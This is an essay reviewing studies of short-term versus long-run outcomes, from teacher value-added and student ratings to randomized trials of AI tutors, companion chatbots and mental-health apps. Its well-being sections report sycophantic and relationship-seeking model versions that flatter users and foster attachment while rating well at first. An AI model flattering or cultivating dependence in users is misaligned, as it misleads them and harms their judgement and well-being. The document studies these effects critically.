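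Which measure works better also depends on the pupil. Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure a Teacher*, found that teachers who were effective as measured either by test scores or by pupils' behavior and grades improved pupils' later education. The test-based measure better explained who attended a more selective college, while the other better explained who enrolled at all. A school that judged teachers only by tests would tend to overlook teachers who keep struggling pupils from dropping out.

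Another approach is to use pupils' test scores from a year later. Gilraine and Pope (2020), in *Making Teaching Last*, divided teachers' value-added into a part that persists to the next year's test and a part that doesn't. They calculated the lasting part, or long-run value-added, by running a standard value-added model with the pupil's score from the following year in place of the current one. Suppose one teacher raises scores by 0.20 this year and leaves pupils 0.04 ahead a year later, while a colleague raises them by 0.12 and leaves them 0.10 ahead. The colleague ranks lower on ordinary value-added but higher on long-run value-added.

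In the large urban district that Gilraine and Pope studied, about 40% of ordinary value-added was lasting. Elementary school pupils whose teachers had high long-run scores later had better grades and fewer absences in high school, and were more likely to graduate. High short-run scores predicted none of these outcomes. The two parts were also negatively correlated, which may mean that teachers give up some lasting learning when they concentrate on the current test.

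Test gains could fade while other benefits remain because an ordinary score mixes a part that fades with a part that lasts. Most of the gain fades, and the lasting part accounts for later outcomes. The lasting part was also associated with better behavior, which fits Jackson's results.

Long-run scores are noisier, however. If a district knew teachers' true scores, dismissing the bottom 5% by long-run value-added would bring two to three times the benefit of using ordinary value-added. Gilraine and Pope predict that, with three years of real data, each replacement would produce 1.2 additional graduates over ten years using long-run scores, compared with 1.0 using ordinary scores. The gain was clearer for the SAT, a college entrance test. Using long-run scores, 1.4 more pupils would take it, compared with no increase using ordinary scores.

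*Alternative Measures of Teachers' Value Added* (Lavy and Megalokonomou, 2024) points the other way. It studied Greek high schools that assign teachers to classes at random. It scored teachers once on their pupils' test results and once on what those pupils went on to do at university. The two scores were highly correlated and predicted long-term outcomes equally well. Neither was correlated with a score based on behavior in high school.

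Random assignment makes sorting an unlikely explanation for this agreement. The difference from Gilraine and Pope's results may come from the setting. Greek universities admit students largely by exam results, so a teacher who raises a pupil's marks can change where that pupil studies, even if the pupil has forgotten the material by the autumn. A fourth-grade test in an American city doesn't affect university admission in this way. How well a short-term score predicts a later outcome therefore depends on what connects the two, and researchers can't assume that the same connection exists elsewhere.

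### Popular professors at the Air Force Academy

Companies that develop AI assistants often ask users to rate the replies, much as universities ask students to rate professors. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compared such ratings with students' later achievement at the United States Air Force Academy, a university for future officers that randomly assigns students to professors in compulsory courses. Introductory calculus students all follow the same syllabus and take the same exams. Professors divide the grading by question, so a lenient professor can do little to raise their own class's marks. All students, including those who plan to major in the humanities, must then take more advanced courses that require calculus, including engineering.

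Carrell and West calculated two value-added scores for each calculus professor, one from students' results in calculus and one from the same students' results in later courses. For both scores, a difference of one standard deviation in a professor's effect corresponded to about 0.05 standard deviations of student achievement, less than for schoolteachers. But the professors whose students did best in calculus were generally not the ones whose students did best afterwards. Senior professors scored lower than lecturers on the calculus measure and higher on the later-course measure.

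Professors with higher student ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus but worse in later courses. The positive relationship with calculus results was statistically significant for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report. The negative relationship with later results was significant at the 5% level for three questions and only at the 10% level for the other three. The professor ranked last for results in later courses was sixth in student ratings and seventh for results in calculus.

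The conflict between current and later results is less certain than the one involving ratings. Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between professors' ranks on the two value-added scores, but they calculated those ranks from shrunken estimates. The variances in their model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, and the covariance behind it is not statistically different from zero. It is safer to conclude that success in calculus barely predicted later success than that it predicted failure.

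The researchers can only guess at the reason. Professors saw the exam in advance, so some may have spent class time on its questions. Students would have found such a class clear and useful, and they could not have known how they would do in aeronautical engineering a year later.

Users of AI assistants are often in a similar position. Someone who rates an explanation of a statistics problem can judge whether it was clear, but not whether they could solve the next problem alone. A high rating is good evidence that people liked the reply, and perhaps that it solved the immediate problem. The academy's results suggest that a company should not treat high ratings as evidence of learning, even when it assigns versions of the assistant at random. Random assignment can show that one version causes higher ratings, but that version could still cause less learning. Ratings may not always mislead,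 since a calculus course for officers differs in many ways from a chat with an assistant. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure the later outcome at least once.

### The surrogate index

Later outcomes can take years to appear, and by then the product has changed. A surrogate is a short-term measure that researchers use to predict the effect on a later outcome. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang showed how to combine several surrogates into one prediction and when that prediction will be right.

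The method needs two sets of data. One is a randomized trial that recorded the surrogates but ended too early to observe the later outcome. The other is older data on people for whom researchers have both. Let Y be the later outcome, S the surrogates and X what people were like at the start. From the older data, the researcher estimates the average later outcome for people with given surrogates and starting characteristics:

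*h(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]*

This is the surrogate index. The researcher calculates it for everyone in the trial and compares the groups:

*predicted long-run effect = average h in the treated group − average h in the control group*

In a trial of tutoring, for instance, the surrogates could be this year's test score and absences, and the later outcome could be earnings at 28. The older data would show how much people with each combination of score and absences earned at 28.

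Even in a randomized experiment, the prediction is correct only if the treatment affects the later outcome entirely through the surrogates. Knowing whether someone received the treatment should then not improve a prediction based on their surrogates and starting characteristics. The index omits any effect that bypasses the surrogates. The condition can also fail if something unrecorded, such as ambition, influences both the surrogates and the later outcome, because the index will then include ambition's effect as if it were the surrogates' effect.

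The relation between surrogates and outcome must also be the same in the trial as in the older data. If employers have stopped caring about test scores since the older group left school, the index will predict an earnings gain that doesn't happen.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California whose later outcomes were already known. Employment during the first year and a half was enough to predict the program's effect on average employment over nine years. This is a favorable case, because early and later employment are the same kind of outcome, and having one job often leads to another. User satisfaction is a much less direct measure of skill than early employment is of later employment.

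### A prediction with the wrong sign

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its writing assistant makes people better writers. The later outcome is users' score, from 0 to 100, on a writing test they take after a year without the assistant's help during the test. The company doesn't want to wait that long, so it uses satisfaction after one month, on a scale from 0 to 10, as the surrogate. In records of earlier users, the average test score was 40 + 3 × satisfaction.

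The old version suggests improvements to people's drafts, and the new one writes the whole text. In a randomized trial, the new version raises average satisfaction from 6 to 8, and the index predicts a benefit of six points. But people who use the new version also write less by themselves, which the company doesn't measure. Suppose each weekly hour of unaided writing is worth four points on the test:

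| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after a month | 6 | 8 |
| Predicted score (40 + 3 × satisfaction) | 58 | 64 |
| Weekly hours of writing without help | 5 | 2 |
| Actual score after a year (20 + 3 × satisfaction + 4 × hours) | 58 | 52 |

The new version makes people six points worse, although the company predicted it would make them six points better. Higher satisfaction adds six points here, perhaps because satisfied users take on more ambitious writing, but the three lost hours of practice take away twelve. These numbers are invented, though trials have found losses of skill among some people who used AI.

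The index was accurate for earlier users because they all wrote for five hours a week without help. At four points an hour, that added 20 points to everyone's score, which is why the old formula starts at 40 and the true one at 20. The new version changed how many hours people wrote without help, so the index was no longer accurate.

Adding hours of practice to the index would correct the prediction only if the company could estimate the effect of an hour's practice from the older data. It can't, because all the earlier users practiced for the same amount of time. It would need data on people who practiced for different lengths of time, preferably by random assignment. Without random assignment, the company might overestimate the effect of practice, because keen writers may practice more and would improve anyway.

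The company can still calculate how large an unmeasured loss would cancel the predicted benefit. If each weekly hour of writing practice is worth four points, losing an hour and a half a week would cancel the six-point gain. A product designed to do people's writing for them could easily reduce practice by that much, so the company should check how much people still write before relying on the index.

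A short writing test after a month, taken without the assistant, would be a better surrogate than satisfaction. Gilraine and Pope's results similarly support testing pupils after they have left the teacher's class. The one-month test might still miss a loss that builds slowly, since three fewer hours a week for four weeks may hardly affect anyone's writing.

The company could also follow some participants in each trial for the full year and compare their test scores with the index's predictions. If the index was accurate for several earlier product changes, the company has some reason to trust it for the next similar one. That record would be weaker evidence for a new version that changes how people work, as this one did when it began writing drafts instead of commenting on them.

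## Trials of learning and skill after AI help

Several research teams have tested people without AI after they had studied or practiced with it, rather than relying on users' satisfaction. Some found that AI made people worse at working alone, and others found that it helped them learn. The tests took place anywhere from a few minutes after the help ended to the end of a course.

### While people still have the assistant

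Researchers measure an aided outcome while people can use AI, and an unaided outcome when they can't. An aided score combines what people can do with what the AI does for them, so it can rise even if they learn less. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems than other students but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version of GPT-4 that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

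Scores on work done with AI help are poor evidence of learning, though they may be all that matters to an employer whose staff will always have an assistant. They can also mislead when AI changes which questions students reach. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practiced math on software with or without AI help. Students with AI attempted fewer questions but were more accurate on the ones they reached. If slower progress kept weaker students from reaching the harder questions, the students who did reach them would be stronger on average, and their accuracy would look better even if AI didn't help them answer.

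### Minutes after the help ends

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Grace Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems to solve alone. The session took about 13 minutes. The second experiment was similar, and the third used reading comprehension.

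| Experiment | People analyzed | Final problems solved (AI group, control group) | Final problems skipped (AI group, control group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57%, 73% | 20%, 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment.

The first experiment has a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. That removed 41 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, because people who couldn't do fractions could get the answers from GPT-5. If the two groups started with the same proportion of such people, about 42 of them stayed in the AI group. If those 42 solved none of the final problems, the other 143 must have solved 74%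 on average, about the same as the control group, so the exclusions could explain the entire difference between the groups.

Grace Liu and colleagues recognized this problem, and in the second experiment they excluded people using a test taken before the AI appeared, which removed about 12% of each group. The gap in problems solved then fell from 16 percentage points to 6, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.36 standard deviations. This estimate is the most trustworthy of the three because it comes from the largest sample.

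The result doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost a skill. The control group had just attempted 11 problems alone and may have done better because it had practiced more. Skipped problems are also hard to interpret. Participants received the same pay however they did, and the researchers told them that wrong answers carried no penalty. Someone who has just watched a machine do fractions instantly may see no point in doing three more by hand, without becoming less persistent at anything that matters to them. Grace Liu and colleagues worry that such effects could build up over months or years, but they didn't test anyone even a day later, so their experiments can't show whether this happens.

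In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, and they solved only 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. This suggests that asking for answers lowers scores, but people chose how to use the AI, so these groups may already have differed. The 12% who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had help from AI, so the people who ignored it were probably different to begin with, although the short, easy test at the start had not detected a significant difference between the groups.

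Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that AI helped students learn. They randomly assigned 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College to a lab that allowed AI or one that prohibited it. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They then took a five-question test without AI. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations, or about a third of a question.

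Only 68% of the students allowed to use AI did so, and almost nobody in the other labs used it. If permission affected learning only through use, the effect on students who used AI because they were allowed to (the complier effect) was about 0.40 standard deviations, which is 0.27 divided by 0.68.

### Why the two results differ

The tasks require different kinds of learning. People get better at fractions by doing them, so someone who asks AI for the answer misses the practice. The Middlebury students needed to understand new facts and ideas, and 57% of those allowed to use AI asked it to explain concepts. Some also had AI write parts of their essays, but the test did not measure essay writing. But this explanation has limits. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in which software engineers used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library and then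 scored substantially worse on a test without it.

The control groups also had different alternatives to AI. In the fraction experiments, the control group worked alone and saw the correct solution after a mistake. At Middlebury, students without AI could search the web, and everyone had a link to an introductory text. AI therefore replaced practice in the fraction experiments, while at Middlebury it supplemented or replaced ordinary reading.

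Time and money may matter as much. In the fraction experiments, an AI user who finished quickly received the same pay for less work. At Middlebury, nobody could leave during the first 50 minutes, and each correct answer earned a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Students with AI spent about as long learning as the others, but they spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information. They seem to have used the time AI saved to learn more. The two studies are too different for a comparison to test this explanation, but an experiment that randomly varied the reward for correct answers could.

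Freedom to use AI is a weaker explanation, because participants in both studies could use it as they liked. In Fischer, Rau and Rilke's *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (2025), some of the 334 university students could use an AI tutor throughout, while others had to read by themselves first. Access to the tutor raised scores by an average of 0.23 standard deviations on an exam that students were rewarded for, and students with unrestricted access did significantly better than those who had to read first.

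### A week later

Contractor and Reyes tested the students again without AI about a week later. Those who had originally been allowed AI still scored 5.1 percentage points higher, so about 76% of the gain remained. The earlier version of the paper put this figure at about 110%, and some of the difference may be because it compared standard deviations rather than percentage points. But with only about a hundred students in each group, both gains are uncertain, and their ratio is even more uncertain. A week is also much too short to compare with the fade-out that researchers found among pupils over several years.

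People's results while using AI can hide learning as well as exaggerate it, as the essays show. In the first session, access to AI hardly changed the overall quality of students' essays. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI, and those who had been allowed it in the first session wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question than the others.

Students who had mostly asked AI to explain things tended to write better essays in the second session. Those who had asked it to write for them lost the gains they had shown in the first. As with the hints in the fraction experiment, students chose how they used AI, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the students.

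AI access also led more students to break the rules during the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for at most a modest share of the gain in scores.

Oreopoulos and Low describe a less encouraging result from a companion experiment in Tennessee that lasted a single class. AI help made students more accurate on the next question, but its estimated effect on a short test a week later was small and imprecise.

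### Encouraging use and teaching people how

A university course takes longer and matters more to students than a paid session. Gallegos (2026), in *Guidance Over Adoption*, ran two randomized experiments in a compulsory econometrics course in Chile. He built an assistant from ten semesters of course materials and gave all students access. Before the midterm exam, a random third of students received three emails encouraging them to use it. Before the final, a new random half received three emails on how to study with it. They recommended working step by step, included prompts for generating practice questions, and told students to check the answers.

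The encouragement increased reported use by 11 percentage points but did not detectably improve midterm results. The guidance raised final exam results by 0.21 standard deviations and the pass rate by 12 percentage points. The improvement came from questions that required written reasoning, with no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions.

Gallegos concludes that guidance matters more than adoption. The first experiment is weak evidence for this because the encouragement changed so few people's behavior. If using the assistant had the same effect as at Middlebury, 0.40 standard deviations, the encouragement would have raised average results by only 0.11 × 0.40, or 0.04 standard deviations. With 101 students in one group and 202 in the other, the standard error would be about 0.12 before any adjustment for background. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of detecting such an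 effect, and we cannot tell from its result whether the assistant was useful.

The guidance result is more informative, but it is hard to attribute to AI alone. The emails increased the share of students who used the assistant mainly as a tutor by 10 percentage points. If only those students had benefited, they would have had to improve by an average of 2.1 standard deviations (0.21 ÷ 0.10), which is implausible. Perhaps the emails also helped students who were already using the assistant as a tutor, or reminded them to do more practice questions. With 289 students, the true effect could also be much smaller than 0.21 standard deviations. A third group that received the same study advice without mention of AI would have shown how much the assistant contributed.

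### At the end of a course

Four larger trials tested what happens when schools or universities introduce AI into their teaching. The table gives effects in standard deviations.

| Trial | What researchers assigned at random | Alternative | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI, Sierra Leone | 48 math classrooms | Ordinary lessons | Math test by an outside organization | +0.26 |
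| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Grades within 18 schools | Usual remedial work, often with other software | School district's standard math test | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Jing Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Access to an AI tutor in a course | Same course without the tutor | Final grades | −0.37 |
| Li and colleagues, 19 universities | Classes | Same course, with the AI tools delayed by a term | Supervised exams without AI | +0.26 to +0.32 |

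Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the trial in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks students questions, in half of their math lessons. Students used it in pairs, after the teacher's introduction and before a class discussion. Oxford MeasurEd wrote and ran the tests and scored them without knowing who had used Gemini. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the gain could be very small or very large.

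The trial measured the effect of the whole lesson plan, including the pair work and discussion. Teachers in both groups had the same training, which rules out teacher training as an explanation for the difference, but the control classes had ordinary lessons, not the same plan with a worksheet in place of Gemini. Some students missed a test, and the AEA RCT Registry lists 1,423 of the 1,763 enrolled students in the sample with both tests.

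Google and Fab AI also estimate that completing 12 hours with Gemini raised results by 0.38 standard deviations. This is roughly the overall effect divided by the 69% of students who reached 12 hours, which assumes that students who stopped at ten or eleven hours gained nothing. The same report estimates a gain of 0.016 standard deviations per hour, or 0.19 over 12 hours, which is half as much. The lower figure is more plausible because it allows for gains among students who fell short of 12 hours.

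Oreopoulos and Low followed students in Tennessee for two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades whose remedial math sessions would use Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. The researchers kept students in the analysis after they left remedial classes. Students leave when they improve, so comparing only those who remained would have excluded the program's successes. It would also have meant that the program's group started significantly behind the control group, although random assignment had made the full groups similar.

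The gains were small, and similar to those expected from earlier research on Khan Academy without AI. Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages sent, 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically in January 2026, but this had no detectable effect on how often students wrote to it. The trial is good evidence that providing an AI tutor doesn't guarantee that students will use it, but it provides little evidence about how much they would learn if they did.

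*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Jing Liu, Sweet and colleagues, studied 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Across all courses, the estimated drop was 0.29 standard deviations and only marginally significant. Activity on the university's learning website fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

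Final grades are harder to interpret than scores on a supervised exam. They often include homework, which students can do with AI, and this could hide a loss of unaided skill. They may also include credit for participation, so a student could lose marks without learning less. The fall in website activity might be harmless if students were asking the tutor about deadlines instead of looking them up, but it could also mean that they had stopped doing the reading. Scores on a supervised exam alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

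Li, Bray and colleagues avoided this problem in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) by using only supervised exams that made AI use practically impossible. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, such as coaching programs and simulated business meetings. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. They compared each class's results with those from earlier terms of the same course, taught by the same instructor. Exam results rose by 0.32 standard deviations when they analyzed individual students' scores and 0.26 when they analyzed class averages.

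The researchers excluded classes after discovering that their exams allowed AI, which they had not planned to do. This removed ten class-terms (one class in one term) and left 44. They also left two classes out of the main analysis because the instructors hadn't properly introduced their tools. Leaving them out weakens the protection of random assignment, but an alternative analysis that kept them gave similar results. The instructors had volunteered and knew when they were using their own tools, so some may have taught with more enthusiasm. Exam results rose, but the estimated effect on student ratings of the courses was slightly negative. As at the Air Force Academy, a researcher who relied on ratings would have drawn a different conclusion about learning.

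Li and colleagues attribute their success to letting instructors design the tools, and contrast it with the Maryland result. Their trial can't establish this, because it had no group that used a standard tutor. Comparing it with the Maryland trial can't either, because the two also differ in outcomes and instructors. A trial could test the claim directly by randomly assigning some classes a standard tutor and others a tool designed by the instructor, then giving both the same supervised exam.

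### Scores from inside the chat

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomized trial of study mode, a version of ChatGPT that guides students instead of just answering. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. One group used ordinary online resources, such as Google Search and YouTube, without AI summaries. Two others had access to different versions of study mode for sessions of about 40 minutes. In microeconomics, students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group, equivalent to averaging 69 points instead of 60. In neuroscience, OpenAI could not detect a difference between the groups. Technical problems reduced some students' study time, and students had no stake in the results.

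The trial compared exam scores. OpenAI also wants to know how learning develops over months, so it has created the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group. Software finds moments in students' conversations when they seem to be learning, then scores whether they achieved their goal and whether the exchange followed good teaching practice. Other software tracks changes in each student's persistence, motivation and planning. The suite also includes established tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, which students take through ChatGPT, and it can add exam results from schools.

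In March 2026, OpenAI said that researchers were studying the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18 over several months. Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* noted at the time that no long-term results had been published.

Scores from conversations can show how students use an assistant, as the Khanmigo messages did. But they can't directly measure the causal effect of having one, because students without it have no conversations to score. They also don't cover what students do elsewhere, so if a student stops writing halfway through a problem, the log looks the same whether she gave up or finished it on paper. A student who asks better questions after three months may have learned more about the subject, or only about how to use ChatGPT.

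In Sierra Leone, software classified 91% of conversations, by volume, as attempts to develop understanding or skills. This figure describes how students used Gemini, but the evidence that they learned more comes from the test given outside Gemini, which students in the control classrooms also took. In Estonia, researchers could check whether the conversation scores predict learning by giving every student the same exam outside ChatGPT. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, they would also need to give that exam to a group of students chosen at random to go without it.

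## Trials of well-being and relationships

Researchers usually have to ask people whether they are lonely, whereas they can test what students have learned with an exam. Some trials that asked people about their well-being found that AI improved mental health, one large trial found that it made people lonelier, and several found no lasting change. The trials tested different kinds of AI and compared them with different alternatives.

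### Friendliness in five strengths

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, studied how 3,534 British adults responded to AI that behaves like a friend. What they call a relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses feelings, talks about itself and shows an interest in the user. The researchers randomized the dose, meaning how strongly the model behaves this way, not how long people use it.

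They could have told the model in words to be more or less friendly, but words give only rough control, and users can undo them by asking for a different manner. Kirk and colleagues changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them in a series of layers. Using thousands of examples that paired a friendly reply with an impersonal one, the researchers trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the activations at one layer makes friendly replies more likely, and subtracting it makes impersonal replies more likely:

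*new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector*

The trial used five values of λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0, the model (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B) behaves as usual. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the model as steadily more friendly as λ rose, while its replies stayed coherent. But the model's score on tests of sycophancy also rose, from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of λ (−1.5 to 1.5), so people who responded to a higher λ may have been responding partly to flattery.

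The main group of 2,028 people talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters or British politics, and to use a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a final survey about a month later. The researchers randomized the model's friendliness within this group too, but they did not randomly assign people to have one session or a month of sessions.

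### Why the first session misleads

After their first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions (positive λ) 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones (negative λ) on a scale from 0 to 100. Over the month, engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones, which reduced the gap to 4 points by the twentieth session. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

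As the appeal faded, attachment grew, as measured by weekly ratings of how sad people were that the week's conversations had ended. People with friendly versions scored 6 points higher on average, and their scores rose faster. But most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so it may reflect the farewell more than steadily growing attachment.

At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% chose to do it. This choice is a useful check on the questionnaires because it records what people did, but it only partly supports their results. A moderately friendly version drew the most goodbyes, though the coldest version also drew many, and the friendly and impersonal versions did not differ significantly overall.

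The friendly versions had no measurable benefit for psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between friendly and impersonal versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but very small average differences between the versions, but they do not rule out an effect of using AI compared with not using it.

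Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of single conversations. A developer who had only the first-session ratings would have chosen the friendly version by a wide margin. After a month, that version was no more helpful than the alternative, had done no more for people's health, and left people sadder to lose it, though it was still slightly more engaging. If its lead in engagement had kept shrinking at the same pace, it would have disappeared after about 12 more sessions, but it might have leveled off before then. Relying on first-session ratings therefore leads to the wrong choice only if the developer cares about something besides appeal, but the ratings greatly overstate the friendly version's advantage in appeal either way.

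Because the trial randomized five strengths rather than two, it could also show that engagement and attachment both peaked at λ = 0.5 and fell at 1, where the model seems to have become too familiar. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to about λ = 0.28. A small increase in friendliness could therefore make a typical product more appealing and its users more attached.

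The results for the single-session group are harder to interpret. After a month of conversations, people with friendly versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Among those who had one conversation, the difference was 1.3 points and not significant. Repetition could explain the gap, but so could timing, because the first group answered straight after their last conversation and the single-session group answered a month after their only one. Any effect of a single conversation might have faded by then. Researchers could separate the two explanations by randomizing the number of sessions and surveying everyone equally soon after the last.

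Kirk and colleagues also warn of a pattern resembling dependence, in which someone wants the AI more while liking it less. They found it in 23% of participants, and estimated that giving 23 people a friendly version instead of an impersonal one would produce one additional case. But they classified people only by whether two trend lines sloped up or down, not by how steeply. Average sadness at parting rose across all participants, and liking for the friendly versions drifted downward, so small changes could put someone in this category. The pattern is a reason to run longer studies, but it doesn't establish that these participants were dependent on the AI.

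### Advice about problems, advice about hobbies

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants answered a follow-up survey two to three weeks later.

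By then, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, but so did 59.5% of the hobby group. Neither figure measures how often the AI changed what people did, since someone who already planned to see a doctor can truthfully report following advice to see one. Asking both groups about the same actions, such as medical appointments and job applications, would measure this better.

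Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on a combined measure of well-being than those who had discussed a hobby. At the later survey the difference was only 0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Luettgau and colleagues describe the early gap both as advice temporarily lowering well-being and as talk about hobbies temporarily raising it, and the result is compatible with either. Since everyone talked to a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

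The hobby group was still useful for judging harm. Roughly 6 to 8% of people in each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety by the later survey. Without the hobby group for comparison, a critic could have blamed the AI's personal advice for every case among the people who received it. The result applies to one short conversation with additional safety filters, not to someone in crisis who talks to a chatbot every night.

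### Flattery and memory

Kirk and colleagues' friendlier versions also flattered people more. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues separated friendliness from flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o had the same instructions about tone and differed only in how they responded to people's views.

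After three weeks of conversations about personal problems, people who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral version. The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people, and they were nearly as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The two groups did not differ significantly in how well other people understood them, in intellectual humility or in how favorably they compared themselves with others, three of the trial's four main outcomes. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so that result needs to be replicated.

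It is also unclear whether flattery lowered social satisfaction or impartial advice raised it. The trial shows that the sycophantic version left people less satisfied than the neutral one did, but the group without AI did not answer the weekly questions about social satisfaction, so neither version can be compared with using no AI. The effect might be smaller in ordinary use, because Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

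In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each version, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. As with friendliness, a company that relied on people's choices after a brief trial would favor a version that looked worse on a later measure.

Memory of earlier conversations can also make a model seem to understand people. In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person a version with summaries of earlier conversations, a summary of a long questionnaire, or no personal information. People in all three groups felt closer to the AI each day, and personalization made no detectable difference to this increase.

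The researchers attribute the growing closeness to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but they compared the same people before and after, with no group that answered the questions without using an AI. The analysis also includes only the 992 of 1,107 participants who finished all five days and passed the attention checks, and people who disliked the AI may have been more likely to leave. Drop-out rates were similar across the three versions, so comparisons between versions are more trustworthy than the trend over time.

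After the first conversation, people with the memory-based version were less inclined to take its advice than people with no personalization. The model had no earlier conversations to draw on yet, so memory can't explain the difference, and the comparison works as an accidental placebo test. The researchers suggest the difference came from the written instructions on how to personalize replies, which the model already had on the first day.

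### Apps and chatbots built for health

General-purpose assistants may improve health less than products built to improve it. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested Mindsurf, an app based on cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The app combines an AI chatbot with guided exercises, self-assessments and a mood diary. The researchers recruited 1,964 Mexican women with at least mild psychological distress and gave a random half free access for three or six months. The other half waited six months for access.

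Access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, averaged over surveys at one, two and six months. Half of the women with access had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of those without. Severe depression also became less common. Experts had predicted an effect less than half as large.

The benefit lasted even though most women stopped using the app. In the first week 82% opened it, but by the end of six months only about 10% did. Angelucci and colleagues think the women had learned habits, such as better sleep routines, that they could keep up without the app. At three months the researchers randomly gave some women in the app group three more months of access, which raised use by 39% but did not improve mental health further. This suggests that late use adds little. The comparison doesn't measure how much early use matters, because every woman in the app group had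 access for the first three months.

Time spent in a product is a poor guide to whether it helps. Kirk and colleagues found that users became attached but saw no health benefit, and this trial found a benefit even though participants did not keep using the product.

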